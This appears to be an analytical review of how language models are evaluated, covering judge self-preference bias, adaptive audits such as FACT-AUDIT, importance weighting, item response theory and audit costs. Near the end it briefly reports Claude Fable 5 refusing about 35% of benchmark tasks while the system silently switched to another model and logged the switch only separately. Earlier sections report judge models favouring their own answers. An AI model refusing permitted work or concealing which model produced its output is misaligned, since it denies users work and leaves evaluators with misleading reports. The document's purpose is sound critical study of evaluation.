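Repetitive writing is a more likely cause. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. When MetricX did the grading, Claude's bias was −0.205 on its most repetitive texts and disappeared on its most varied ones. The biases of Gemini and GPT-4.1 fell by about a third. However, when GPT-4.1 also did the grading, using varied texts made almost no difference to its bias.

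Some texts degenerated into repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the same word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation replaces the repeated words with "various other activities". Gemini repaired its own broken texts slightly more often than the other models did, but it still kept the repetition in about 90% of the Aymara ones.

### Is the bias weaker in English?

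FACT-AUDIT's cases are in English, which these models write fluently. When Xu and colleagues had the models write in English and translate into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was no more than about 0.15 in either direction. In Chinese-to-English translation, each model still gave its own translations the best average grade, but by 0.05 points or less on the six-point scale. The grades were all close to the maximum, which left little room for bias to show.

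The models also wrote open-ended chat prompts and graded the replies. In English, Gemini's and Claude's bias nearly disappeared, but GPT-4.1's was −0.205, about the same as its −0.218 in Bemba. Xu and colleagues' description of the English bias as near zero therefore doesn't fit GPT-4.1, which is made by OpenAI, the developer of GPT-4o.

Xu and colleagues' results for weaker models are more reassuring. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3-32B in the same order on Bemba tests, so Xu and colleagues consider frontier models adequate for ranking much weaker ones. GPT-4o's double role in FACT-AUDIT therefore probably had little effect on the ranking of the smaller Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. It could easily have affected the order of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, whose results were close.

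### When a model repeats the mistakes in its own answer key

The translation tests had no answer key, whereas every FACT-AUDIT case has a reference answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied tests with keys, which makes their results more relevant to factual questions. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the scores with those on two human-made benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Because some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's score $a$ by the average score $\bar{a}$ of a group of reference models on the same test:

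$$\text{bias} = \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{own}}} - \frac{a_{\text{human}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{human}}}$$

A positive bias means a model does better, relative to the average, on its own test than on the human-made one. Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, against an average of 64%, and 69% on the human-made test, against an average of 60%. Dividing each score by the average gives relative scores of 1.25 and 1.15, so the model's bias is 0.10.

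The seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A human-made test is a better baseline than one made by a rival model, but contamination can distort it. A model trained on MATH scores too high on it, which hides some of the model's self-bias.

Yuan and colleagues then separated three sources of bias.

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
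|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model's own questions, reworded and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | Human-written questions with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong answers in the key make up 67% of the three sources combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Their share is so large because they raise the score of the model that wrote the key and also lower its rivals' scores. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but make their mistakes on different questions. If the first model writes the key and later repeats its ten mistakes, it scores 100%. The second model scores 80%, because it loses ten points for its own mistakes and another ten for correct answers that contradict the key.

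Models don't repeat themselves that reliably, but a smaller effect could explain GPT-4o's lead in FACT-AUDIT. Human reviewers found faults in about 9.7% of the reference answers. If GPT-4o shared 80% of those mistakes, Qwen2.5-72B shared 40%, and each mistake a model didn't share counted as a failure, GPT-4o would lead by 3.9 percentage points, close to its actual lead of 4.0. Nobody has measured how often either model shares these mistakes, and some were probably too minor to cause a failure, so the calculation shows only that self-bias could be large enough to matter.

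An adaptive audit might widen the gap, because when a model fails a case with a faulty answer key, the audit would add similar cases for that model only. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested adaptive audits, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Do judges favour their own factual answers?

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on factuality. Human writers prepared 1,719 requests, each with a document, and three judge models checked whether the document supported every claim in a reply. Because people wrote the requests, any self-bias must come from the grading. On average, the judges rated replies from their own models 3.23% higher than replies from other models.

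The results behind that average differ greatly between judges. The table gives the percentage of replies each judge accepted as accurate, averaged over the public and private requests.

| Judge | GPT-4o's replies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.3 | 85.0 |

Gemini, which was not one of the two models being compared, scored Claude one point above GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored itself half a point above Claude, a shift from Gemini's result that is too small to distinguish from chance. Claude scored itself almost seven points above GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored at least two Gemini models above itself on both sets of requests. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't strongly favour itself as a judge when it is given the evidence, as it is in FACT-AUDIT's evidence mode. The results don't cover closed-book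 claims, where GPT-4o also supplies the facts.

Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself lower than other judges did in a comparison of hallucinations in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). It placed itself second to o3-mini-high, while o3-mini-high and Llama 4 Maverick both found that Gemini gave the fewest hallucinated replies.

Judges seem to favour themselves more when they rank long, open answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Even judges whose answers were among the worst did this, so good models recognising good work can't fully explain the bias.

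A reliable answer key may reduce self-preference, but the evidence conflicts. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found relatively little self-preference when judges compared short answers with a supplied correct answer. *Graders should cheat* (2025) found that reference answers and other guidance made judges less partial to long or heavily formatted replies to questions about images, but didn't reduce their preference for their own replies. FACT-AUDIT's justifications leave more room for taste than short answers do, and the reference answer meant to limit the judge's bias comes from the same model as the judge.

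A preference for length can also look like self-preference if the judge's own model writes long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than human annotators did.

There is less direct evidence on whether models do better on factual questions they wrote themselves. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) shows how to test this, though with social dilemmas instead of facts. It used GPT-4.1 to write the scenarios and then Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a second version. Gemini did best on both, which the paper takes as proof that the test doesn't favour the model that wrote it. The result doesn't prove this, because GPT-4.1 could have gained something from its own scenarios and still lost. The paper would need to check whether the gap between the two models changed between versions.

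### Mixing model families

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to have several models build a test together. The models pool their lists of topics and reword one another's questions. Before settling the answer to a question, the model that wrote it sees how the others answered. Finally, a program merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test.

Across three tasks and two ways of writing questions, the changes to topics, wording and answers, together with mixing and weighting, cut the average bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation with scores on human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the improvement came from mixing the questions. In mathematics, with one question-writing method, the changes to topics, wording and answers reduced the bias from 0.121 to 0.100, mixing reduced it to 0.022, and weighting reduced it to 0.014.

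Mixing questions from several models reduces bias largely because each model writes a smaller share of the test, such as a seventh when seven models contribute equally. In one comparison, an unweighted mix of three models left a bias of 0.031, while a mix of seven left 0.008. A target model from outside the group wrote none of the questions, so it could still be at a small disadvantage. The weighting could also penalise a test that contradicts a mistake most of the models share.

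A test written by several models isn't always better than one written by a single good model. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 models write questions from documents and compared the model rankings these produced with rankings on human-written questions. On multiple-choice questions, a mix of five writers had a rank correlation of 0.91, about the same as Llama 4 Maverick alone (0.92). On open-ended questions, the mix had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.85 for Gemma 3 27B alone.

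An audit can also use judges from different model families. In 2023, Bai and colleagues used Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Vicuna as examiners alongside GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed having several models score each answer independently and combining the scores. Jacovi and colleagues average the scores from their three judges, and FactArena also mixes families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that someone could still select judges to favour a particular family.

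The most useful change to FACT-AUDIT would be to get the reference answers from a source other than GPT-4o. A model from another family could write them, or the agents could take them from documents, as Li and colleagues do in AutoBencher. Checking the existing grades would be easier still. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which models from the same family and from other families grade identical answers, so that differences in the questions can't affect the comparison. Lin and colleagues could ask Claude and Gemini to regrade GPT-4o's and Qwen2.5-72B's replies without showing them GPT-4o's reference answers. This would reveal any bias in the grades and reference answers, but not in GPT-4o's choice of questions.

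## What does an adaptive score measure, and can it rank models?

The failure rate in an adaptive audit would depend on which questions the agents chose to ask, even if every answer key were right and every judge impartial. An auditor finds the most errors by asking about subjects where the model does badly. To estimate how often the model gets facts wrong, the auditor needs to ask questions in the same proportions as people do, or correct for the difference.

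### Finding errors and estimating how common they are

Suppose 90% of the questions people ask a model are about common facts, and it gets 5% of those wrong. The other 10% are about rare facts, and it gets 40% of those wrong. Its error rate on the questions people ask is therefore 8.5% (4.5% from common facts plus 4% from rare ones). An auditor who has noticed that the model is weak on rare facts asks 1,000 questions, 200 about common facts and 800 about rare ones. The model misses 10 of the common facts and 320 of the rare ones, so its failure rate in the audit is 33%.

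Importance sampling, the statistical method on which Lin and colleagues base FACT-AUDIT, can recover the 8.5% from the same answers. Let $p(x)$ be how often question $x$ comes up in real use and $q(x)$ how often the auditor asks it. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the model gets the question wrong and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[F(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The left side is the true error rate. The right side is an average over the auditor's questions, with each error multiplied by a weight, $p(x)/q(x)$. The weight is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for common facts and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for rare ones. The 10 errors on common facts therefore count as 45 and the 320 errors on rare facts count as 40, which makes 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%. (This works only if the auditor has some chance of asking every question that the model would get wrong.)

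The weights correct the average, but the estimate is still imprecise because more than half of it rests on ten errors on common facts, each of which counts 36 times as much as an error on a rare fact. The margin of error is about ±2.7 points, compared with ±1.7 points for 1,000 questions drawn at random from real use. A mix of roughly 800 common questions and 200 rare ones would give the most precise estimate. But the model would then make only about 120 errors instead of 330, which would give developers fewer examples to fix.

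### Is FACT-AUDIT's score an upper bound?

FACT-AUDIT's theory includes the weights, but its scores don't. Lin and colleagues explain that $p$ and $q$ are intractable in practice, which is fair. Nobody knows how often people ask about secret Moon colonies, or how likely GPT-4o was to write that particular claim. They therefore average the results without weights, and they claim that this gives an upper bound on the target model's weakness:

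$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{q}[F(x)]$$

(Their $F$ is proportional to one divided by the grade, but the same reasoning applies to a failure rate.)

They argue that the audit draws its cases from the region where $q$ is high, so $p/q$ is below 1. But if the auditor could ask every question that people ask, and no others, the weights can't all be below 1, because they average 1 over the auditor's questions. In the example, 80% of the questions have a weight of 0.125 and 20% have a weight of 4.5, which averages to 1. If the audit leaves out some questions, all its weights could be below 1, but the bound then covers only the questions it includes, and the model might be getting all the others wrong.

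When the auditor's questions do cover the same ground as real use, the size of the error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[F] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[F] = -\operatorname{Cov}_{q}\left(F,\,\frac{p}{q}\right)$$

The unweighted rate is too high if the model fails more often on the questions that the auditor oversamples, and too low if it fails less often on them. Suppose the same auditor, still drawing 80% of its questions from rare facts, tests a model that gets 20% of common facts wrong but only 5% of rare ones, perhaps because its developers trained it mainly on scholarly text. The true error rate is 18.5%, but the audit's unweighted rate is 8%.

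Whether the score is an upper bound therefore depends on how well the search found the model's weak spots. The evidence for FACT-AUDIT is mixed, since the failure rate fell over successive iterations. Even if later cases were harder than earlier ones, they could still be easier than the real questions people ask. Lin and colleagues would need to test the same model on a sample of real claims to settle this.

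They also treat every case as equally likely in real use, so that rare knowledge isn't neglected. This is a defensible choice of what to measure, but the weights are still necessary, because even if $p$ is the same for every case, those that the agents are more likely to write should count for less. It also isn't clear what "equally likely" means for claims that an agent can word in countless ways.

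FACT-AUDIT reports something close to an average over scenarios, since each scenario seems to contribute 30 cases. Mismatched headlines therefore count as much as multi-step reasoning, regardless of how often people encounter each. A rough correction would be to collect real fact-checking requests, sort them by scenario, and weight each scenario's failure rate by its share of the requests. This would correct the balance between scenarios, but not the choice of cases within them.

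### How active testing keeps the weights

When the questions already exist, a tester can search for errors and still estimate how common they are. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) starts with a large pool of test inputs that have no answers yet, because people would have to be paid to supply them. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how badly the target model will do on each input. The tester then draws inputs at random, giving those with larger predicted errors a higher chance of being selected, and records each input's chance.

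If the pool has $N$ inputs and the tester can afford $M$ answers, the estimated error is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r_m}\right)$$

Here $L_m$ is the target model's error on the $m$-th input, and $r_m$ is the tester's chance of drawing that input divided by the chance under an even draw. If every remaining input is equally likely to be drawn, $r_m$ and the weight $v_m$ are both 1. If the tester can label 100 inputs from a pool of 1,000, the first input drawn has a weight of 0.55 if it was twice as likely to be drawn as under an even draw, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. The fraction in front of the bracket accounts for the fact that the tester can't draw the same input twice.

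In theory, the ideal tester would draw each input in proportion to the model's error on it. When answers are either right or wrong, this means asking only questions that the model gets wrong. The unweighted failure rate would then be 100% for any model that ever makes a mistake. With importance weights, a single question would give the true rate, because each error would have a weight equal to that rate, which is 0.085 in the earlier example. Lin and colleagues invoke the same ideal for FACT-AUDIT, but it gives the right answer only if the weights are included.

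When Kossen and colleagues gave their program the true errors, which a tester would not know in advance, the weighted estimates were exact. In a realistic version without the true errors or weights, the estimates were clearly too high. They also give every input a minimum chance of selection, so that no weight becomes enormous when the surrogate is wrong. On image-recognition tasks, active testing needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision.

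Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate gets a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. It can also be much smaller than the target, so a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could guide the testing of the 70-billion-parameter version. In their main comparison, on four text-classification datasets, the typical estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling. They also developed a way to estimate the likely error from a single run, which FACT-AUDIT lacks.

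Active testing is vulnerable to wrong labels, however. It did badly on a set of film-review sentences when the larger Llama 2 model served as both target and surrogate. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 sentences with the largest target errors were mislabeled. Removing sentences with large errors solved the problem. The likely cause is that target and surrogate agreed on the correct label, so the surrogate gave the mislabeled sentences a low chance of selection. Each one that was selected added a large false error multiplied by a large weight. The problem did not occur with the smaller surrogate, presumably because it agreed with the target less closely.

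An audit whose agents write new questions can't use these weights directly, because nobody knows how likely an agent was to write a particular question. SEA comes closer to meeting this requirement because it searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. But after its first batch, it tests only paragraphs that resemble earlier failures, and weighting can't correct for paragraphs that had no chance of selection. SEA could use the weights if it drew part of every batch at random from the whole collection and recorded each paragraph's chance of selection.

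### The mix of questions can change the score

A ranking doesn't require true error rates. An audit that overstated every model's errors to the same extent would still rank the models correctly. But the bias in an adaptive audit can differ between models, partly because of the mix of questions.

Lin and colleagues ran separate audits of three models in which every case used the same test mode. The table shows the failure rates.

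| Target model | Claim only | With evidence | With a comment thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.05% | 10.61% | 15.40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.86% | 20.83% | 39.58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.80% | 38.16% | 45.29% |

GPT-4o's failure rate is 19.0% if 60% of its cases are bare claims, 20% come with evidence and 20% come with a thread. It is 14.1% if 20% are bare claims, 60% come with evidence and 20% come with a thread. This difference of about five percentage points comes only from the mix of cases, and it is larger than GPT-4o's four-point lead over Qwen2.5-72B in the main results.

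In an extreme case, the mix could reverse the order of two very unequal models. GPT-4o does far better than Qwen2.5-7B in all three modes. But if GPT-4o got only bare claims and Qwen2.5-7B got only claims with evidence, Qwen2.5-7B would rank higher, with a failure rate of 20.83% against GPT-4o's 23.05%.

In the main audits, the agents chose the mode of each case, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often they chose each one. If the rates in the table carried over to the main audits, GPT-4o's overall score of 12.02% would mean that at least 70% of its cases came with evidence, while Qwen2.5-7B's 31.76% would mean that at most 61% did. GPT-4o may therefore have had an easier mix. This is weak evidence, because the rates don't carry over exactly. On complex claims, GPT-4o failed 14.05% of cases in the main audit but at least 16.33% in each of the separate ones. The mix of modes alone can't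 explain that lower rate, so chance or differences in how the cases were written must have contributed. Publishing the number of cases in each mode would show whether GPT-4o had an easier mix.

The mix of cases also affects how large the gap between two models appears. On social rumours, Qwen2.5-7B failed 44.76% of the cases with evidence and 20.95% of those with threads, while GPT-4o failed 11.39% and 13.70% respectively. The gap was 33 percentage points with evidence and seven with threads. Evidence made most cases easier, but rumours were harder for Qwen2.5-7B with evidence than with a thread.

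### Tests aimed at one model

Two audits with the same mix can still differ in difficulty, because the agents tailor the cases to a particular model. Phang and colleagues measured how much a ranking depends on the adversary, the model that a test is designed to defeat. They took four existing datasets, two about inference between sentences and two with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and removed the examples that an adversary found easy. These were the examples that simple classifiers, trained on the adversary's internal representations, usually got right. They repeated this with each of 18 models as the adversary and tested all 18 on each filtered dataset.

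The ranking changed depending on the adversary. On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. Their scores were then so close that a few answers could change the order. Rankings were more stable on the multiple-choice datasets, where the stronger models still tended to do better.

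When the same model was both the adversary and the model being tested, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The same thing seems to happen when people write questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the parts of Adversarial NLI written to fool it, while most other models scored near chance.

The filtering also favoured examples that people disagree about. Five annotators had labelled each example in the two inference datasets, and they had agreed less often on the examples that survived, especially when the adversary was stronger. A ranking of the best models therefore depended heavily on the most disputed labels. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest combining several adversaries to spread the handicap, but say this wouldn't solve the problem of disputed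 labels.

Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and discarding old examples isn't the same as writing new ones, so these effects may be larger or smaller in an adaptive audit. SEA's results are more relevant to larger models and factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 made fewer errors than the eight-model average on AutoBencher's common set of questions, but more than average on the questions that SEA found for each model separately.

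Song and colleagues also tested seven of the models on one another's hard questions, leaving out DeepSeek-R1 to save money. The other models found the questions chosen for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini relatively easy, and those chosen for DeepSeek-V3 relatively hard. The gaps SEA found in the two GPT models may be peculiar to them, while those it found in DeepSeek-V3 may be common to most models. If so, two models with the same error rate on their own questions could differ considerably in what they know.

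Even the similarity between two models depended on which model's hard questions they answered. The correlation between GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's results was 0.917 on GPT-4o's hard questions but only 0.423 on GPT-4o mini's. Song and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o mini has learned fewer facts. It would then get most of the questions that GPT-4o gets wrong wrong too, while GPT-4o would correctly answer many that GPT-4o mini gets wrong.

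### How could the scores be made comparable?

The easiest fix for FACT-AUDIT would be to compare the models on their seed cases alone, which Lin and colleagues have already graded. The seeds for the starting scenarios, up to 270 per model, should be nearly the same for every model. With 270 cases, a failure rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about four points, small enough to distinguish GPT-4o from Llama 3.1 8B but probably not from Qwen2.5-72B.

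A larger test would pool the cases from all the audits, freeze them and give the whole set to every model. All the models would face the same questions, and people could check the answer key. The 13 audits produced 13,470 cases, including many near-duplicates among the seeds. But the pool would still be unfair to some models. The agents wrote 39% of the cases during audits of Llama models and 7% during the audit of GPT-4o. A model that arrived later would have an advantage because none of the cases were written for it. Comparing two models only on cases from the audits of other model families would reduce the problem. Once frozen, the pool would also be a fixed benchmark, with the usual risks of contamination and saturation.

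If the mix of scenarios and modes were fixed, the agents could still adapt the cases within each category. In FACT-AUDIT, complex claims made up 30% of the cases for Gemma 2 9B and 48% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But giving the three categories equal weight for every model changes the published ranking very little. GPT-4o's failure rate becomes 11.7% and Qwen2.5-72B's 15.8%, and only Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B swap places. The same calculation for test modes would be more informative, since a model's failure rate can double from one mode to another, but it would require the missing counts. A fixed mix also can't correct for harder cases within a category.

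#### A common scale of difficulty

School tests have long faced the same problem when pupils answer different questions. One solution is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker on a single scale. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models. They model the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

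$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If $a_j$ is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. A model that gets half of the questions right at difficulty 2 is therefore stronger than one that gets half right at difficulty 0, although both have failure rates of 50%.

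Fluid Benchmarking first estimates the difficulty and discrimination of existing benchmark questions from the results of 102 models. When it tests a new model, it picks the question with the highest value of

$$I_j = a_j^2\,P_{ij}(1 - P_{ij})$$

The adaptive test then updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next question. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that the selection rule favours questions that match this estimate and discriminate well between stronger and weaker models. If two questions discriminate equally well, one that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly is nearly three times as informative as one with a 90% chance.

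This form of adaptive testing aims to estimate ability rather than find failures. Every model tends to get about half of its questions wrong, so the raw failure rate is useless as a score, and the estimated ability is used instead. The rule also tends to avoid faulty questions, which an audit that follows failures tends to collect. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong labels, and the factor $a_j^2$ makes the rule unlikely to select such questions.

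In tests on six models at many stages of training, the method gave steadier results on MMLU than random selection and better predictions of rank on a related benchmark, with one-fiftieth as many questions. With 50 questions per benchmark, its predicted ranks were off by an average of 8.8 places, compared with 15.2 for one rival method. With 100 questions, its advantage over a stronger rival was smaller, with an average error of 8.7 places compared with 9.8. The common scale accounted for the better rank predictions, while choosing questions adaptively mainly made the results steadier.

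Fluid Benchmarking needs results from many models before it can use a question, so it doesn't work for a claim an agent has just written. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, offer a way to add new questions to an existing scale. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, starts with anchor questions whose difficulty they estimated from the answers of nine reference models. A new model answers some of the anchors. If its ability seems to lie outside the range of the reference models, a program writes questions that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then answer the new questions, and their results are used to place those questions on the scale.

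The scale was fairly stable when Wang and colleagues left out one reference model at a time. The order of difficulty hardly changed, and the omitted model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.08 units. But short adaptive tests were much less reliable for models outside the range. In the test of whether a model gives in when a user argues against it, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus had an estimated ability of 3.13 on the full set of anchors but only 1.78 on the short test. Falcon-H1R-7B had 2.47 and 2.40, so the two models changed places. After the program added 50 new questions, the short test's estimate for Phi-4-reasoning-plus rose to 2.35, still just below Falcon's. None of the four test areas was factual recall or fact-checking, so the method's accuracy on those is unknown.

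A common scale also assumes that questions hard for one model are generally hard for others of similar ability. Model-specific weaknesses violate this assumption. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one group of StressEval cases. If success on a question has little to do with a model's overall ability, the question's estimated discrimination will be low and Fluid Benchmarking will rarely select it, even though an auditor investigating DeepSeek-V3.2's weaknesses should use it often.

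## What does an adaptive audit cost, and how can it work with a fixed benchmark?

Lin and colleagues say a FACT-AUDIT audit takes about six hours and costs about $25 per target model, or about $325 for all 13 models. That is 2.4 cents for each of the 13,470 cases. It isn't clear whether the $25 covers one run or the three they mention, or whether it includes the two graphics processors they used. SEA's searches cost $29 to $77 per model. These amounts are small, but auditors have to pay them again for every new model, while the makers of a fixed benchmark pay for most of their work once.

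### The cost of human review

Let $B$ be the cost of building a fixed benchmark and $t$ the cost of running one model on it. Let $a$ be the cost of one audit and $r$ the cost of having people review its results. For $n$ models, the totals are

$$\text{fixed} = B + nt, \qquad \text{adaptive} = n(a + r)$$

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a refreshed benchmark for detecting fake news, gives figures for part of $B$ and for $t$. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote its 4,392 claims for $55.93, and GPT-4o mini could do the same job for $2.34. Each claim appears three times with different evidence, so testing a model takes about 13,000 answers and costs between $0.64 and $9.27, less than a tenth of a cent per answer. FACT-AUDIT costs far more per case because GPT-4o writes and grades each one during the audit, while a LiveFact answer is a single label that a program can compare with the answer key.

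Neither of these costs includes human labor. The LiveFact researchers reviewed every claim themselves in at least three rounds, and Lin and colleagues don't report the cost of the annotators who read 600 of their cases.

We can roughly estimate the cost of human review from HalluHard, where two students took about ten hours to check some 120 claims, or five minutes per claim. At $36 an hour, that is $3 per claim. Reviewing GPT-4o's 119 failures in FACT-AUDIT would then cost $357, about 14 times as much as the audit itself. Reviewing all 4,912 failures from the 13 audits would cost about $14,700.

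Suppose a fixed benchmark of 1,000 questions costs $12,000 to build, at 20 minutes of paid work per question, and $5 to run on each model. Audits at $25 each, with no human review, would be cheaper for fewer than 600 models. If people reviewed every failure, the fixed benchmark would become cheaper at the 32nd model if every model failed as rarely as GPT-4o, and at the 11th if each had the average number of failures in Lin and colleagues' audits. The wages and times are guesses, but review accounts for most of the cost of an audit under almost any plausible figures. Reviewing only a sample of a weak model's failures would save money and show how often the answer key is wrong, but not which of the unread cases are faulty.

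A stronger auditor would also raise $a$. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a budget of $25 for 1,000 cases would cover 1,000 tokens read and 425 written per case. FACT-AUDIT makes at least six calls to its auditor model for each case the Prober writes, and the Prober's prompt alone contains ten earlier cases. A 1,000-case audit with Fable 5.2 as the auditor would therefore probably cost several times $25.

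Fixed benchmarks also need maintenance after release. Google's researchers had to repair SimpleQA a year after it came out, and any benchmark that leaks or saturates needs new questions.

### Can other researchers repeat or check an audit?

Lin and colleagues released their code and printed the agents' prompts, so others can repeat the procedure, but they won't get the same test. The Prober and the Appraiser run at temperature 1, and each new case depends on earlier ones, so a small difference in the first scenario can change much of what follows.

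The score will also change from one run to the next. If a model's true failure rate is 12%, two audits of 990 cases can differ by almost three percentage points through chance alone. The actual spread may be larger because two runs can also use different scenarios.

This randomness makes selective reporting easy. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running tests under different conditions to get the best score. With an adaptive audit, a developer could get a better score by re-running the test under the same conditions. If a model's true rate is 12%, the lowest of ten runs would typically be about 10.4%. Fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing all of them would prevent this.

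The models also change. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a page in a software directory, Anthropic promises not to retire it before 9 November 2027, so anyone who builds an audit on it can count on only a year of access. A model's name may also not identify which version was used. Lin and colleagues say they tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but describe the model behind the agents only as GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues tested a version from August 2024.

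With a fixed benchmark, the model being tested can still change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones originally launched. But a tester can at least put the same benchmark questions to the new version, whereas if the model that writes an audit's questions becomes unavailable, its replacement will write a different test.

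Sometimes a model other than the one being tested answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test. The system switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through those tasks and recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the response. An audit that saved only the responses would attribute Opus's mistakes to Fable, then generate more questions about them.

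If an audit can't be repeated exactly, others can still check it from its records. These are the ones they would need:

| What to save | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| Every case in order, with its scenario and evidence | Whether the questions are clear and how the search moved |
| Reference answers, with all drafts and sources | Whether the answer key is right |
| The target model's replies, with grades and comments | Whether people or another judge would give the same grades |
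| Prompts, code and settings | Whether the agents followed the published method |
| The exact version of every model, and which one wrote each reply | Whether the scores belong to the model named |
| Rejected cases, abandoned runs and human corrections | Whether anyone left out inconvenient results |

iAgentBench, the set of questions about current events from Dammu and colleagues, is a good model for much of this. Each question comes with the period it covers, the sources, the findings that support the answer, and the decisions and reasons of all three judges. For the sources, the published fields contain web addresses and other metadata, though, and web pages change. Saving the full text would be safer, but it can conflict with copyright. Xu and colleagues keep only the titles, publishers and dates of news articles for that reason.

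### What refreshed tests offer

A regularly updated test avoids some of these difficulties because every model tested in the same period gets the same questions. LiveFact's first edition covers 737 news events from November 2025, and Xu and colleagues plan a new edition every month.

Each event has three sets of search results: those available up to three days before the headline date, up to that date, and up to three days after it. A model must use one of these sets to label each claim real, fake or ambiguous. One answer key contains the final truth, and another contains the verdict that the evidence justified at the time. Under the second key, the correct label for a true claim can be "ambiguous" three days before the event and "real" three days after it.

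This tests whether a model can tell when there isn't yet enough evidence for a verdict, which ordinary fact-checking datasets miss. With the earliest evidence, GPT-5.2 gave the final verdict for 47.6% of claims and the verdict justified by that evidence for 80.7%. Llama 3.3 70B gave the final verdict for 44.9% but the justified one for only 23.7%, because it kept choosing "real" or "fake" without enough evidence. However, 84% of claims are ambiguous at that stage, so a model that always answered "ambiguous" would give the justified verdict more often than any of the 18 models in the main results. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives the three labels equal weight, and GPT-5.2 ranks first on it.

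Fake and ambiguous claims can be hard to tell apart. One published "fake" claim is that a leaked bulletin shows three stranded Chinese astronauts have used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. One "ambiguous" claim is that China delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit the evening television news. Headlines may not settle either of them. Distinguishing such claims takes expert review, which Xu and colleagues say limits how many they can release each month. Three rounds on 4,392 claims require more than 13,000 judgments, or about 220 hours at one minute each.

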